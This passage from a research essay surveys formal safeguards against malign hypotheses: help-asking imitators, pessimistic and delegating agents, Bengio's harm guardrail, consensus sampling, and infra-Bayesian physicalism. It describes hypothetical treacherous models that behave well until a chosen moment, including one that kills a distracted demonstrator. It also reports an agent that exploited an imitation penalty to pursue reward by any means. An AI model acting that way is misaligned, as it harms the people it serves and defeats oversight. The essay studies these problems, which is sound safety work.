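If α is 0.1, the imitator ignores R, which has only 0.05 of the total weight. The lowest probability for A is then 0.6 and the lowest for B is 0.1, so the imitator asks for help with probability 0.3. If α is 0.01, the imitator includes R, which lowers the minimum for A to 0.1, and it asks with probability 0.8. The imitator ignores R when α is above 0.05. When α is above about 0.26, it also ignores Q and copies P without ever asking.

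Now suppose R is the true policy, so the demonstrator would choose A only 10 per cent of the time. The imitator that ignores R takes A with probability 0.63, which is 0.6 from its own choices plus 0.03 from the times it asks and the demonstrator picks A. The imitator that consults R takes A with probability 0.18.

That second figure illustrates a general rule. As long as the true policy is in the set the imitator consults, the probability of any action is at most (1 + q) times its probability under the demonstrator, where q is the probability of asking. Here that limit is 1.8 times 0.1, or 0.18. An action the demonstrator would never take has probability zero. The other policies in the set can lower an action's probability but can't raise it above this limit, so simulators can make the imitator ask a question but can't make it act on their prediction.

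Each answer also changes the weights. If the demonstrator answers B, the weights of P, Q and R become about 0.33, 0.47 and 0.21, which quadruples R's weight. If the answer is A, R's weight falls to 0.006, and an imitator with α at 0.01 stops consulting R. Dropping R would be a mistake if R were the true policy, because the protection lasts only while the true policy stays in the set.

### What the theorems say

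The main assumption, realisability, is that the demonstrator's policy is one of the policies the imitator started with, with prior weight w. The imitator can start with infinitely many policies, provided they can be listed, and the theorems don't require the environment to be simple or ever to restart. Earlier formal work on imitation assumed restarts, which is reasonable for a driving agent only if it gets a new car after every crash.

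The simplest theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the true policy stays in the consulted set forever. If w is 0.05, an α of 0.01 guarantees a probability of only 80 per cent, while an α of 0.0005 guarantees 99 per cent. The proof uses the fact that 1 divided by the true policy's weight is never expected to rise. The same bound applies to a share whose price is not expected to rise. The chance that the price ever multiplies by 100 is at most 1 in 100, since otherwise one could make money on average by buying the share and waiting.

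The theorem on questions bounds the probabilities of asking, q₁, q₂ and so on, over the imitator's whole life. If |A| is the number of available actions, then

expected value of Σ qₜ³ ≤ |A| · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12).

Since the sum is finite, the probability of asking must shrink towards zero. The total number of questions can still be infinite, as it would be if qₜ were 1/√t, whose cubes have a finite sum. But the expected number of questions in the first t steps grows no faster than t^(2/3), so making a run a thousand times longer raises this limit only about a hundredfold.

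The proof starts from ordinary prediction, where the learner sees every outcome. Cohen and Hutter's team show that a weighted blend of the top few hypotheses converges on the truth. A hypothesis that makes up at least a fraction α of the blend can't stay far from the truth while the blend approaches it, so the consulted hypotheses end up agreeing. In ordinary prediction, this argument bounds a sum of squares. The imitator sees what the demonstrator does only when it asks, so each term in the sum gains another factor of q and the squares become cubes.

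Halving α multiplies the bound by eight. Because α must also be smaller than w, the bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether a better proof could remove it. They suggest starting with a long run of questions and using the resulting weights as the new prior. If half the rival policies get each answer wrong, the true policy's weight nearly doubles with each question. But if one rival errs only at step 1, another only at step 2 and so on, the weight hardly rises. Malign hypotheses would behave more like the rivals in the second case.

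The last theorem concerns events that the demonstrator would be unlikely to cause. It needs a further assumption, fairness, which says that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Let p be the probability of some bad event within t steps if the demonstrator acted throughout, and let S be t² times the bound on questions above. The probability that the imitator keeps the true policy in its set and the event happens is at most

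S / [ln(S/27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + S^(1/3) / (3p^(1/3)))]³.

This bound goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly, because p appears only inside a logarithm. The chance that the imitator drops the true policy, which is at most α/w, must be added to the bound.

A toy example in the paper shows how loose these bounds are. The demonstrator is a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as a Michelin star, and for each client and feature the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 3^12, or about half a million, possible policies. With α at 10^(−14), the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, and no client left. Clients want a recommendation in about three steps out of eight, so the imitator asked for help with about 4 per cent of recommendations.

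If all the policies start with equal weight, the theorem on questions limits the sum of the cubed probabilities to about 2 × 10^50 for this example, but the sum has only 32,768 terms, so it can't exceed 32,768 anyway. The theorem on unlikely events gives a bound below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than one in 10^(10^19). The theorem on staying in the set gives a much more useful bound, with the chance of the true policy ever dropping out below about one in 190 million.

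The toy example doesn't test the defence against simulators, because none of its half-million policies behaves normally until a special moment and then deviates. It shows only that the learner's questions can quickly become rare when no policy is adversarial.

The assumptions also leave gaps. Cohen and colleagues accept that any computer model of a person will be somewhat wrong, so the true policy will often be missing from the list. A commenter on Cohen's post noted that "the user does this" and "the AI does this" are physically different events, and that an attacker might exploit the difference. Fairness rules this out by assumption. Rohin Shah thought the result did little about what makes the problem risky in practice. But he rejected the charge that it assumed the problem away, because Bayesian updating can select a malign model and the algorithm stops this with some probability.

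### A pessimist that pursues reward

An imitator can do little better than the person it copies. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already applied worst-case reasoning to an agent that pursues reward. The agent's hypotheses are models of the world, and it selects them from the heaviest down until they cover a fraction β of the total weight, say 95 per cent. It then judges each plan by its lowest expected reward across those models and follows the plan that scores highest.

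This agent has a mentor who can act in its place. The agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, according to their weights, and uses them to calculate the reward the mentor would earn. The mentor acts if that reward exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of handing over goes to zero. Their safety theorem covers any event E that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. With probability at least

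1 − (1 − β)/w_E,

the agent never causes E unless E has happened before. The designers needn't know how to describe E. The quantity w_E is the prior weight of a world-model that matches the true world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever.

That world-model has the same structure as a malign hypothesis. Evidence can't count against it before E happens, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it in the set and avoids E. If describing E takes 20 extra bits, w_E is about a millionth of the true world's weight. To keep the chance of failure below 1 per cent, 1 − β must then be about a hundred-millionth of the true world's weight.

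Simulators could still influence such an agent with threats. If one plan is worth 0.8 in the true world-model and another is worth 0.5, a malign model in the set can make the agent prefer the worse plan by predicting zero reward for the better one and 0.5 for the worse one. The influence may not last, because the mentor sometimes steps in and carries out the better plan, which shows that the forecast was false. With one of the random margins that Cohen and Hutter suggest, the chance of this is at most 15 per cent at each step. Under the safety theorem, the agent still won't cause anything unprecedented.

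However pessimistic the agent is, it doesn't learn to imitate its mentor exactly. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward of tails. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. This increases its reward, but it means Cohen and Hutter can't guarantee that events will unfold much as they would under the mentor. The imitation theorems were an attempt to provide such a guarantee.

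### Delegating to avoid traps

Vanessa Kosoy came to the same idea from a different problem. Most reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error from rewards, have guarantees only if no mistake is permanent. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two possible worlds. In one, action *a* earns a reward forever and action *b* leads to a state with no reward and no way out. In the other, the actions are swapped. No agent can find out which world it is in without risking the trap, so it needs outside help.

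Her agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each of which describes both the world and an adviser. It picks one at random, weighted by probability, and follows the best plan for that hypothesis over a fixed period. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it still holds implies that the adviser would never take that action in that state. If one does, the agent delegates and the adviser acts instead. The agent permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability drops below a threshold η.

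The adviser must be "sane" in Kosoy's sense, meaning that it never walks into a trap and that it takes the best long-term action with at least some small probability ε. The agent then learns something each time it delegates, because its hypotheses disagree about what the adviser might do. Each answer supplies at least about ηε of information, and the agent's initial uncertainty is only ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most about (ln N)/(ηε).

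With suitable settings, if the learner looks 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on delegations grows about tenfold and the bound on the share of reward lost falls to a tenth. The chance of discarding the true hypothesis is at most about ηN, where η is the threshold for discarding a hypothesis and N is the number of hypotheses. For a thousand hypotheses and a threshold of one in 100,000, this is 1 per cent.

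These results cover a finite list of hypotheses and worlds with a fixed, finite number of states, all of which the agent can see. In such a world, a hypothesis can't predict accurately until a chosen date and then change unless the visible state includes a clock, but it can be accurate everywhere except in a state that the agent rarely visits. Kosoy's theorem therefore covers some hypotheses that resemble malign ones, but not the programs containing evolving agents that make the Solomonoff prior a worry.

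### Refusing an action instead of asking

Asking takes time, and sometimes nobody is available. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead use a guardrail to check actions proposed by another system. The guardrail calculates the probability of harm under each plausible theory of the world and rejects the action if the highest probability exceeds a limit.

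The set of plausible theories is defined as in the imitation algorithm. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate in the set. For example, suppose three theories with weights 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 put the chance of harm at 1, 2 and 60 per cent. The weighted average is 4.2 per cent, so a guardrail with a limit of 10 per cent would allow the action if it used the average. It would reject the action if it used the highest estimate, provided α is at most 0.05.

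Simulators in this set can block a harmless action by exaggerating its danger, but they can't get a harmful one approved as long as the true theory remains in the set and predicts the harm. The guardrail can't learn from a person that an alarm was false, and Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem. One remedy they mention is bringing back a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

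An experiment tested the guardrail on a gambling game with ten levers, in which a reward above a certain limit makes the machine explode. Each of 10,000 episodes lasted at most 25 pulls. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected little and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The game had at most 1,024 theories and none was malign, so the experiment measures how much reward is lost to caution but doesn't test whether that caution protects against simulators.

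| Design | What the hypotheses describe | Worst case | What happens in case of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (Cohen and colleagues) | The demonstrator's policy | Lowest probability for each action | The demonstrator acts |
| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | The world, with separate models of the mentor | Lowest expected reward for each plan | The mentor acts |
| Delegating agent (Kosoy) | The world and the adviser together | Any hypothesis on which the adviser would never take the action | The adviser acts |
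| Guardrail (Bengio and colleagues) | The world, including harm | Highest probability of harm | The guardrail rejects the action and asks nobody |

### Newer theorems about asking for help

Some later work relaxes Kosoy's restrictions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that tries to maximise its chance of never causing a catastrophe. They prove that, in general, any such agent either asks its mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause one. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, the agent's rate of asking and its shortfall compared with the mentor can both go to zero.

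*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to agents that pursue reward in worlds with infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes. Over time, the reward lost and the number of questions asked per time step both approach zero. The agent achieves this by applying what it learns in one state to similar states. This is sensible in most settings, but a malign hypothesis treats a single moment differently from others that look just like it, and the theorem's assumptions rule out much of that problem.

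Cohen's later work shows why an ordinary imitator is a poor foundation for a more capable agent. Developers often train a language model to imitate people and then train it further for reward, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this penalty may constrain the agent very little. For any policy that fits the data, a slightly longer program behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues reward by any means. If the extra code takes 30 bits, the imitator must assign that switch a probability of at least about one in a billion, even if the people it imitates would never make it. An agent that always makes the switch therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about 30 bits over its whole life.

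More data of the same kind barely helps, because something simple and unprecedented can always happen next. The problem comes from a hypothesis built like a malign one, but the agent itself exploits it, so no simulators are needed. To see whether this could happen in practice, the team trained an agent for reward with a penalty for straying from Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral tended not to give simple behaviour a very low probability, and the agent exploited this, with bad but not catastrophic results.

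Their remedy is to use the help-asking imitator as the foundation instead. As long as the true policy stays in the set, the imitator gives no probability to anything the demonstrator would never do, so the agent has no such behavior to amplify. Nobody has tested this, because the imitator requires too much computation and no good approximation exists yet. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) also defend imitation in general, replying to six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction, including one Christiano made in 2016.

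### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the AI safety organisation LawZero are pursuing a design called Scientist AI, a predictor meant to have no goals of its own. An early proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), cites the harm bound. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest formal account. The predictor learns from statements labelled as either established facts or merely things someone said. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predicted risk of harm from releasing it is too far above the risk from staying silent.

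This guardrail uses a single estimate, the predictor's approximation of the full weighted average over hypotheses. It doesn't search for the most alarming plausible theory, so in the example with three theories it would use 4.2 per cent instead of 60. It therefore needs less computation and is less prone to false alarms, but a hypothesis with little weight can no longer block an action on its own.

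The paper's main theorem is that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all possible predictors with the same training score, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio, Richardson and their co-authors haven't measured R or C, but they argue that both should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards a predictor for its effects on the world.

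The theorem concerns predictors that depart from the correct weighted average. If malign hypotheses dominate that average, a perfectly trained predictor will reproduce their predictions. The paper addresses this case by requiring that the exact average be safe to use behind the guardrail, but it leaves open whether the average would detect the relevant hazards. Scientist AI therefore offers an argument that a predictor won't acquire goals during training, but it presupposes an answer to the malign-prior problem.

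### Tests with language models

Researchers have also built systems that compare several language models and abstain when they disagree. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai et al., 2025) describes an algorithm that draws an answer from one of k models at random. It accepts the answer with a probability that depends on how likely the answer is under the s models that give it the lowest probability, and abstains if no answer is accepted after a set number of rounds. With s = 1 and one round, this is the imitator's rule without the weights, and it abstains on P, Q and R with probability 0.8. That probability falls to 0.4 with s = 2 and one round, and to about 0.11 with s = 1 and ten rounds.

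The method assumes that at least s of the models are safe. According to *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), its protection weakens sharply if an adversary controls the unsafe models, which is the relevant case for simulators. The proposed repair records how the models behave when sampling fails and excludes those it identifies as unsafe. In the malign-prior setting, such a rule would have to avoid excluding an honest hypothesis in the minority.

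*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that giving a guardrail's predictions of consequences more control over an agent's actions didn't steadily improve safety. The benefit varied between models and tasks, and the guardrails used much more computation and sometimes stopped agents from finishing their work. These guardrails didn't take the worst case over a set of theories, so the results are better evidence about the quality of current predictions than about the harm bound.

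Hypotheses can also agree on a wrong answer. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines groups of language models that answer medical questions and discuss them over several rounds. On one standard set of exam questions, the level of agreement at the end barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.512 where 0.5 is chance. A measure based on how the agreement formed scored 0.696. A learner that asks for help only when its hypotheses disagree would have missed many of those shared mistakes. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming that one of the hypotheses is exactly right and that the learner still consults it.

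## How wide a margin a deferring learner needs

A deferring learner stays protected from simulators as long as it keeps consulting the intended hypothesis. Whether it does so depends on the threshold α its designers choose and on the bit advantage of the malign hypotheses, which is unknown.

### The threshold condition

Suppose the malign hypotheses lead by d bits, so that together they weigh 2^d times as much as the intended hypothesis. In the worst case, each of them also outranks it. The imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed compares the intended hypothesis's weight, T, with the total for it and everything ranked above it. That total is T + 2^d·T, so the imitator keeps the hypothesis only if

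α ≤ 1 / (1 + 2^d).

For a lead d of more than a few bits, the required α is about 2^(−d). A lead of 10 bits needs an α of about one in a thousand, and a lead of 30 bits needs one in a billion. Malign hypotheses that weigh less than the intended one aren't included in the sum, so they can't exclude it.

A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* gave an example of what happens when α is too large. There are ten billion equally weighted policies, and all but one are malign. The malign ones behave perfectly until the demonstrator is distracted, and then they all choose the action that kills the demonstrator. If α is one in 10,000, the imitator consults only 10,000 policies, and the chance that the true one is among them is one in a million. If the true one is missing, the consulted policies all agree on the fatal action, so the imitator takes it without asking. The dead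 demonstrator responds to every later question by doing nothing, and the imitator eventually concludes that doing nothing had been the demonstrator's policy. With α at one in ten billion, the imitator would have consulted every policy and asked first.

Meeting the condition once isn't enough, because each answer changes the weights. The chance of ever dropping the true policy is at most α/w, where w is that policy's starting weight. If α and w are both 2^(−d), this bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. With seven bits of margin (α = w/2^7), the bound falls below 1 per cent, and with ten bits it falls below 0.1 per cent.

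### Always pausing or excluding the truth

A reader of Xu's essay suggested an AI that consults its supervisor whenever its motives conflict. Kosoy saw a dilemma: such a learner may either stop constantly or ignore the truth. She thought any margin wide enough to prevent constant pauses would let the malign hypotheses win, because for a Cartesian learner they are astronomically more likely than the true one.

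Christiano thought thresholds stop being practical once malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999 per cent of the weight. At that limit the intended hypothesis holds a billionth of the weight, so it has to come within about 30 bits of the malign ones. Kosoy expected removing bridge rules to close much of the gap, but Christiano doubted that this would be enough.

The theorem on questions shows how little it guarantees at that margin. Suppose there are two possible actions, and that α and w are both 2^(−30). The expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is then at most

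2 × 2^90 × (24 × 2^30 + 12) ≈ 6 × 10^37.

If every policy is deterministic, the probability of asking is always 0 or 1, so this is also a limit on the expected number of questions. An imitator acting a million times a second could ask at every step for 2 × 10^24 years without exceeding it. Adding the seven bits of margin multiplies the limit by another two million.

This is only an upper bound. In the travel-agent example, the imitator asked only a few hundred questions with an even smaller α, although none of its policies was malign.

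### How many questions malign hypotheses can force

Christiano described a case in which any learner would have to ask a great many questions. The learner has N equally likely hypotheses, only one of them true, and faces a long series of decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On an ordinary decision, one malign hypothesis disagrees with all the others and is wrong, but on one crucial decision the hypothesis that disagrees with the rest is the true one. The learner can't tell which kind of decision it is facing, so it has to ask every time until the crucial decision arrives, and the number of questions grows in proportion to N. Cohen agreed that no algorithm could do better here, and that his own bound was worse.

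He also pointed out that a large lead doesn't always require many questions. If one malign hypothesis has a billion times the weight of the truth, a single question is enough to stop it when it deviates. The number of questions depends on how many hypotheses outweigh the truth and whether they deviate separately. For deterministic policies, with α and w both equal to 2^(−d), the possible numbers of questions are very far apart.

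| Malign lead (d) | One malign hypothesis | 2^d equal ones, deviating separately | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 question | About 1,000 | 5 × 10^13 |
| 30 bits | 1 question | About a billion | 6 × 10^37 |
| 100 bits | 1 question | About 10^30 | 10^122 |

A person who answered one question a second would need about 32 years to answer a billion.

Christiano expected that if a malign program were much shorter than the intended one, there would be many malign programs. If a malign program is 100 bits shorter, there are about 2^100 ways to pad it with extra code without making it longer than the intended one. He wouldn't be surprised by a 100-bit gap between models a trillion bits long, since that is one part in ten billion. Copies that differ only in meaningless padding would contain the same agents and deviate at the same time, so one answer would remove them all.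 But the extra bits could also do something useful, and those variants might well deviate at different times.

Cohen doubted that simulators would spread out their attempts. He argued that using up the demonstrator's willingness to answer questions would help every malign hypothesis, but the one that deviates would lose weight and gain nothing. He also expected the best moments for treachery to be scarce, so many simulators would choose the same ones. Christiano replied that if the designers will answer only a billion questions and there are a billion competent malign hypotheses, at least one should do as well as it could by exploiting the billionth-best opportunity, because otherwise it has missed an opportunity.

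Cohen rejected a fixed budget. The malign hypotheses have to commit first, and the imitator asks a question whenever one of them deviates. He measured success by the percentage of steps that need a question, so he would count a long delay between attempts as success even if the attempts never stopped. This approach works as long as the designers keep answering. Cohen noted that simulators might wait, hoping the operators would quietly raise α after the billionth question.

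Kosoy sketched an algorithm that asks far fewer questions in the worst case than the theorem allows. Its designers must know an upper limit ε on the total prior weight of malign hypotheses and a lower limit δ on the weight of the true one. With two possible actions, the learner acts without asking if every remaining hypothesis agrees, or if those favouring one action outweigh the rest by more than ε. In the second case, the malign hypotheses can't have decided the outcome. At first, each question removes about half the remaining weight. Later, each question removes at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more, which can happen at most about ε/δ times.

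If ε/δ is 2^30, that comes to about a billion questions. Christiano accepted this count for people who behave deterministically. For people whose choices are partly random, he expected the count to be the square of the ratio, or about 10^18. He also thought there was a significant chance that the ratio is 2^100 or more.

Randomness in the demonstrator's choices increases the number of questions because a malign hypothesis can disagree with the true one by very small amounts. Suppose the demonstrator chooses action A half the time, and a malign hypothesis gives it 51 per cent. An imitator consulting only this hypothesis and the true one asks on 1 per cent of steps, and the malign hypothesis loses about 0.0003 bits per answer on average. If it starts 30 bits ahead and α is 2^(−30), it must lose 60 bits before the imitator stops consulting it. That takes roughly 200,000 questions over 20 million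 steps. During that time, the simulators raise the probability of A only from 50 to 50.5 per cent.

The learner also has to find and run the hypotheses it consults. Christiano expected efficient algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time, so consulting all the others could multiply the computation needed for each prediction by ε/δ. Kosoy answered that a malign hypothesis is itself an efficient algorithm, and it must somehow represent both its own plan and the world it is imitating. If it can do that, an efficient learner should be able to consider both too.

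### Mistakes that a question doesn't prevent

The imitator asks before it acts, so it can stop an irreversible action in time. But another commenter on Cohen's post pointed out that a malign hypothesis might do harm without any action by the imitator, through the physical side effects of running the hypothesis, whatever it predicts. The best remedy this commenter knew of was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it.

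Waiting for an answer can also be dangerous. Christiano asked what would happen if many AI systems stopped to ask at once, for instance because the same event triggered disagreement within each of them. Kosoy assumes in her sketch that asking never makes safe behaviour unsafe, and she said people should question this assumption. A system that controls a time-critical process would need a safe way to wait as well as someone to ask.

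A trained network may also fail to notice that it needs help until it has made its mistake. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the far right of the level. They then moved the coin and let the agent ask for help from a second agent trained on the new levels. When the first agent asked based on uncertainty about which action to take, it usually asked at the far wall, after passing the coin. This was still better than never asking, but asking at random moments worked significantly better.

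Trinh and colleagues traced the failure to the agent's internal state, which didn't appear to represent the coin. They measured one network's uncertainty rather than disagreement between several, but if none of the networks in a group represented the coin, it would not make their outputs differ.

The demonstrator can also make mistakes. Plaut and colleagues' theorems about avoiding catastrophe allow for an imperfect mentor, but they guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as that mentor. In the imitator's case, a mistake can also weaken the defence. Suppose the malign hypotheses lead by 20 bits and α is 2^(−30), which leaves a margin of 10 bits. If the demonstrator then does something that the malign hypotheses predicted with certainty but the intended hypothesis gave a probability of one in a thousand, that one choice uses up almost the whole margin. A smaller α widens the margin,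 but it also means more questions and so more chances for the demonstrator to make a mistake.

### Disagreement among trained networks

In practice, designers would probably compare a handful of trained networks instead of ranking every hypothesis. If training worked like drawing a hypothesis at random according to its weight, and malign hypotheses led by 30 bits, five networks would have about five chances in a billion of including the intended hypothesis. An even chance would require more than 700 million networks. A group of ten would probably include the intended hypothesis if the lead were about three bits.

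Real networks may also be less varied than random draws. Evan Hubinger argued in his exchange with Kosoy that networks trained by the same basic process tend to behave alike, and that the variation between them probably shrinks as they get larger. Kosoy suggested creating variety by starting networks from different random settings or evolving a population of them. Cohen agreed that networks might share errors, and said he claimed only to have solved the problem in theory.

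Recent work on language models supports the concern about shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked pairs of models to judge the same claims, using 15 open models and five datasets. If one model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and another accepts 5 per cent, both will accept 0.5 per cent of them if their mistakes are independent, and 5 per cent if their mistakes overlap completely. In the experiments, both models in a pair accepted about 13 per cent of false claims when they answered in text. In the worst case, 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

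Choosing models from different developers barely helped. Their errors were less correlated, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell slightly with one way of reading their internal states and rose slightly with another. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find the false claims among those that both models accepted. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on familiar datasets but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones.

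Adding models has limited benefits. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged 1,000 items but provided only about as much information as two independent judges would. All nine were right on 290 items and wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been less than one. A system that asked a person whenever any judge dissented would have asked about at least 659 items, and up to 15 per cent of the answers it gave without asking would still have been wrong. Kosoy's dilemma can therefore arise on a small scale even without malign hypotheses.

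Asking whenever one model dissents can catch mistakes that a majority vote misses. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so checking every dissent would have given a chance to catch nearly all the majority's mistakes.

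Disagreement between models can also reveal errors that are not apparent from one model alone. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) finds that an answer is more likely to be wrong when a second model assigns it low probability, even if the first model is confident. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a second model's disagreement exposed a faulty translation that the system had already accepted. The paper concludes that disagreement is strong evidence that something needs checking, while agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is correct. This is a difficulty for a deferring learner, which acts without asking only when its hypotheses agree.

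These studies measure ordinary mistakes, and none includes a model that behaves well until a chosen moment, so they can't show whether disagreement would expose one. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* distinguishes two kinds of fault. Someone who plants a hidden trigger in one model gains little if the other models are safe, but a prompt that defeats one model's safety training often defeats many others. Malign behaviour would be a shared fault of the second kind if it came from a bias that all the networks acquired in training. Better models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes.

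## Changing what hypotheses describe and how predictions are used

Christiano thought deferring stops being practical once the intended hypothesis is more than about 30 bits behind the malign ones. Designers could try to stay within that limit by removing the source of the simulators' advantage, which Vanessa Kosoy traces to bridge rules. David Matolcsi thinks the bigger mistake is asking a learner for probabilities when the consequences of a decision are what matter.

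### Hypotheses that need no bridge rule

The laws of physics describe fields and particles, not camera pixels, so a Cartesian learner can't use them as a hypothesis without a bridge rule linking them to its observations. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) suspect that this rule takes more bits to describe than the laws do. Such a learner initially assigns about the same probability to being a clump of dust in space as to being a robot, because the two bridge rules are about equally long. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth observes that Solomonoff induction doesn't expect to be running on a computer, although anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of that universe.

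Simulators can use a much shorter rule by writing the learner's data into something that is easy to describe in terms of their own physics, such as the spins of certain electrons. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, Kosoy suggested that this might save a hundred bits, making the simulation hypothesis 2^100 times as likely. A learner can usually overcome a hundred-bit disadvantage after a modest number of errors, but Kosoy and Appel point out that those errors are unacceptable when a malign hypothesis determines what they are.

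Their remedy is an agent whose hypotheses describe the world from outside. It works in four steps.

1. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical state of a world and about what various programs output. The agent's own observations don't appear in it.

2. A calculation called the bridge transform works out which programs that world runs. Roughly, a world runs a program if its physical state depends on the program's output. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the world contains only a lamp. The lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and with probability 0.2 if it is 1. These two distributions overlap by 0.3, so the chance that the program isn't running is at most 30 per cent. If the lamp behaved the same way whatever the output, the program might not be running at all.

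3. The agent knows its own source code and looks for it among the programs the world runs. If the world runs that code on certain inputs, those are the inputs the agent would expect to see there.

4. The agent compares policies. For each one, it supposes that its code follows that policy and works out the expected loss. It then picks the policy with the lowest loss.

"Infra-Bayesian" refers to how the agent handles ignorance. A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent prepares for the worst distribution in the set. Suppose the agent sees one bit a day and can model only the pattern on even days. A Bayesian learner that treats the odd days as coin flips may fail to learn the even-day pattern if that guess is wrong. An infra-Bayesian learner can leave the odd-day bits unspecified. The bridge transform also needs to leave program outputs unspecified.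 With ordinary probabilities, it would imply that more or less every program is always running.

Suppose, for illustration, that our world takes 400 bits to describe and its bridge rule takes 300, while the simulators' world takes 420 bits and its bridge rule takes 180. A Cartesian learner counts both the world and the bridge rule, so it compares 700 bits with 600 and favours the simulators by 100 bits. Kosoy and Appel's agent counts only the world, so it compares 400 bits with 420 and favours the intended hypothesis by 20. The agent's source code picks it out within each world, so no hypothesis needs extra bits to do this.

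The new form also makes the descriptions of some sudden changes longer. If someone throws a towel over a Cartesian learner's camera, every pixel goes black. Adding the exception "when all the pixels are black, the laws of physics change" makes a Cartesian hypothesis only slightly longer. In terms of particles, a black camera image is a very complicated event, so the exception becomes long. Kosoy and Appel estimate that it adds roughly the length of the agent's source code. This penalizes exceptions written into a hypothesis, but not simulators, who can deviate without any extra code.

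Kosoy and Appel prove several properties of the bridge transform, for example that applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. They also prove that their method agrees with the ordinary one when there is a sharp boundary between agent and world, provided nobody simulates the agent in situations that never happen. These theorems cover only finite sets of programs and physical states, and none of them concerns simulators. The argument that malign hypotheses lose their overwhelming lead is informal. Kosoy and Appel hadn't yet defined a natural simplicity prior for their hypotheses, and without one the lengths in the example have no exact meaning. About a year later, Kosoy reported little progress on the theory's open problems but no new faults in it.

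### How much of the lead would remain

Kosoy and Appel accept that simulators could still attack their agent, but they expect the malign hypotheses to be close enough to the true one for a "consensus" algorithm, such as a deferring learner, to work. In the comments on Xu's essay, Christiano agreed that removing bridge rules would take away one of the simulators' advantages. But he thought they would keep the anthropic update, which Xu guessed was worth 30 to 40 bits, enough to use up Christiano's whole limit.

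Kosoy asked what a simulation hypothesis would still have to explain once the bridge rules are gone. Only the laws of physics are left, and she saw nothing about them that a malign hypothesis explains and the true one doesn't. Her objection is a good reply to the part of the simulators' advantage that comes from explaining the learner's special position, but it is less convincing if the simulators' own world is simpler than ours. If their world took 350 bits in the example instead of 420, they would lead by 50 bits even without bridge rules. Neither Kosoy nor Christiano estimated how likely it is that the simulators' world is simpler.

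She also argued that an AI should sometimes believe in simulators. Physicists can't derive the value of the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force, from anything deeper. Suppose a study of possible civilisations showed that they like to simulate worlds with exactly that value. People would count this as evidence that they live in a simulation, and Kosoy thought an AI would be rational to do the same.

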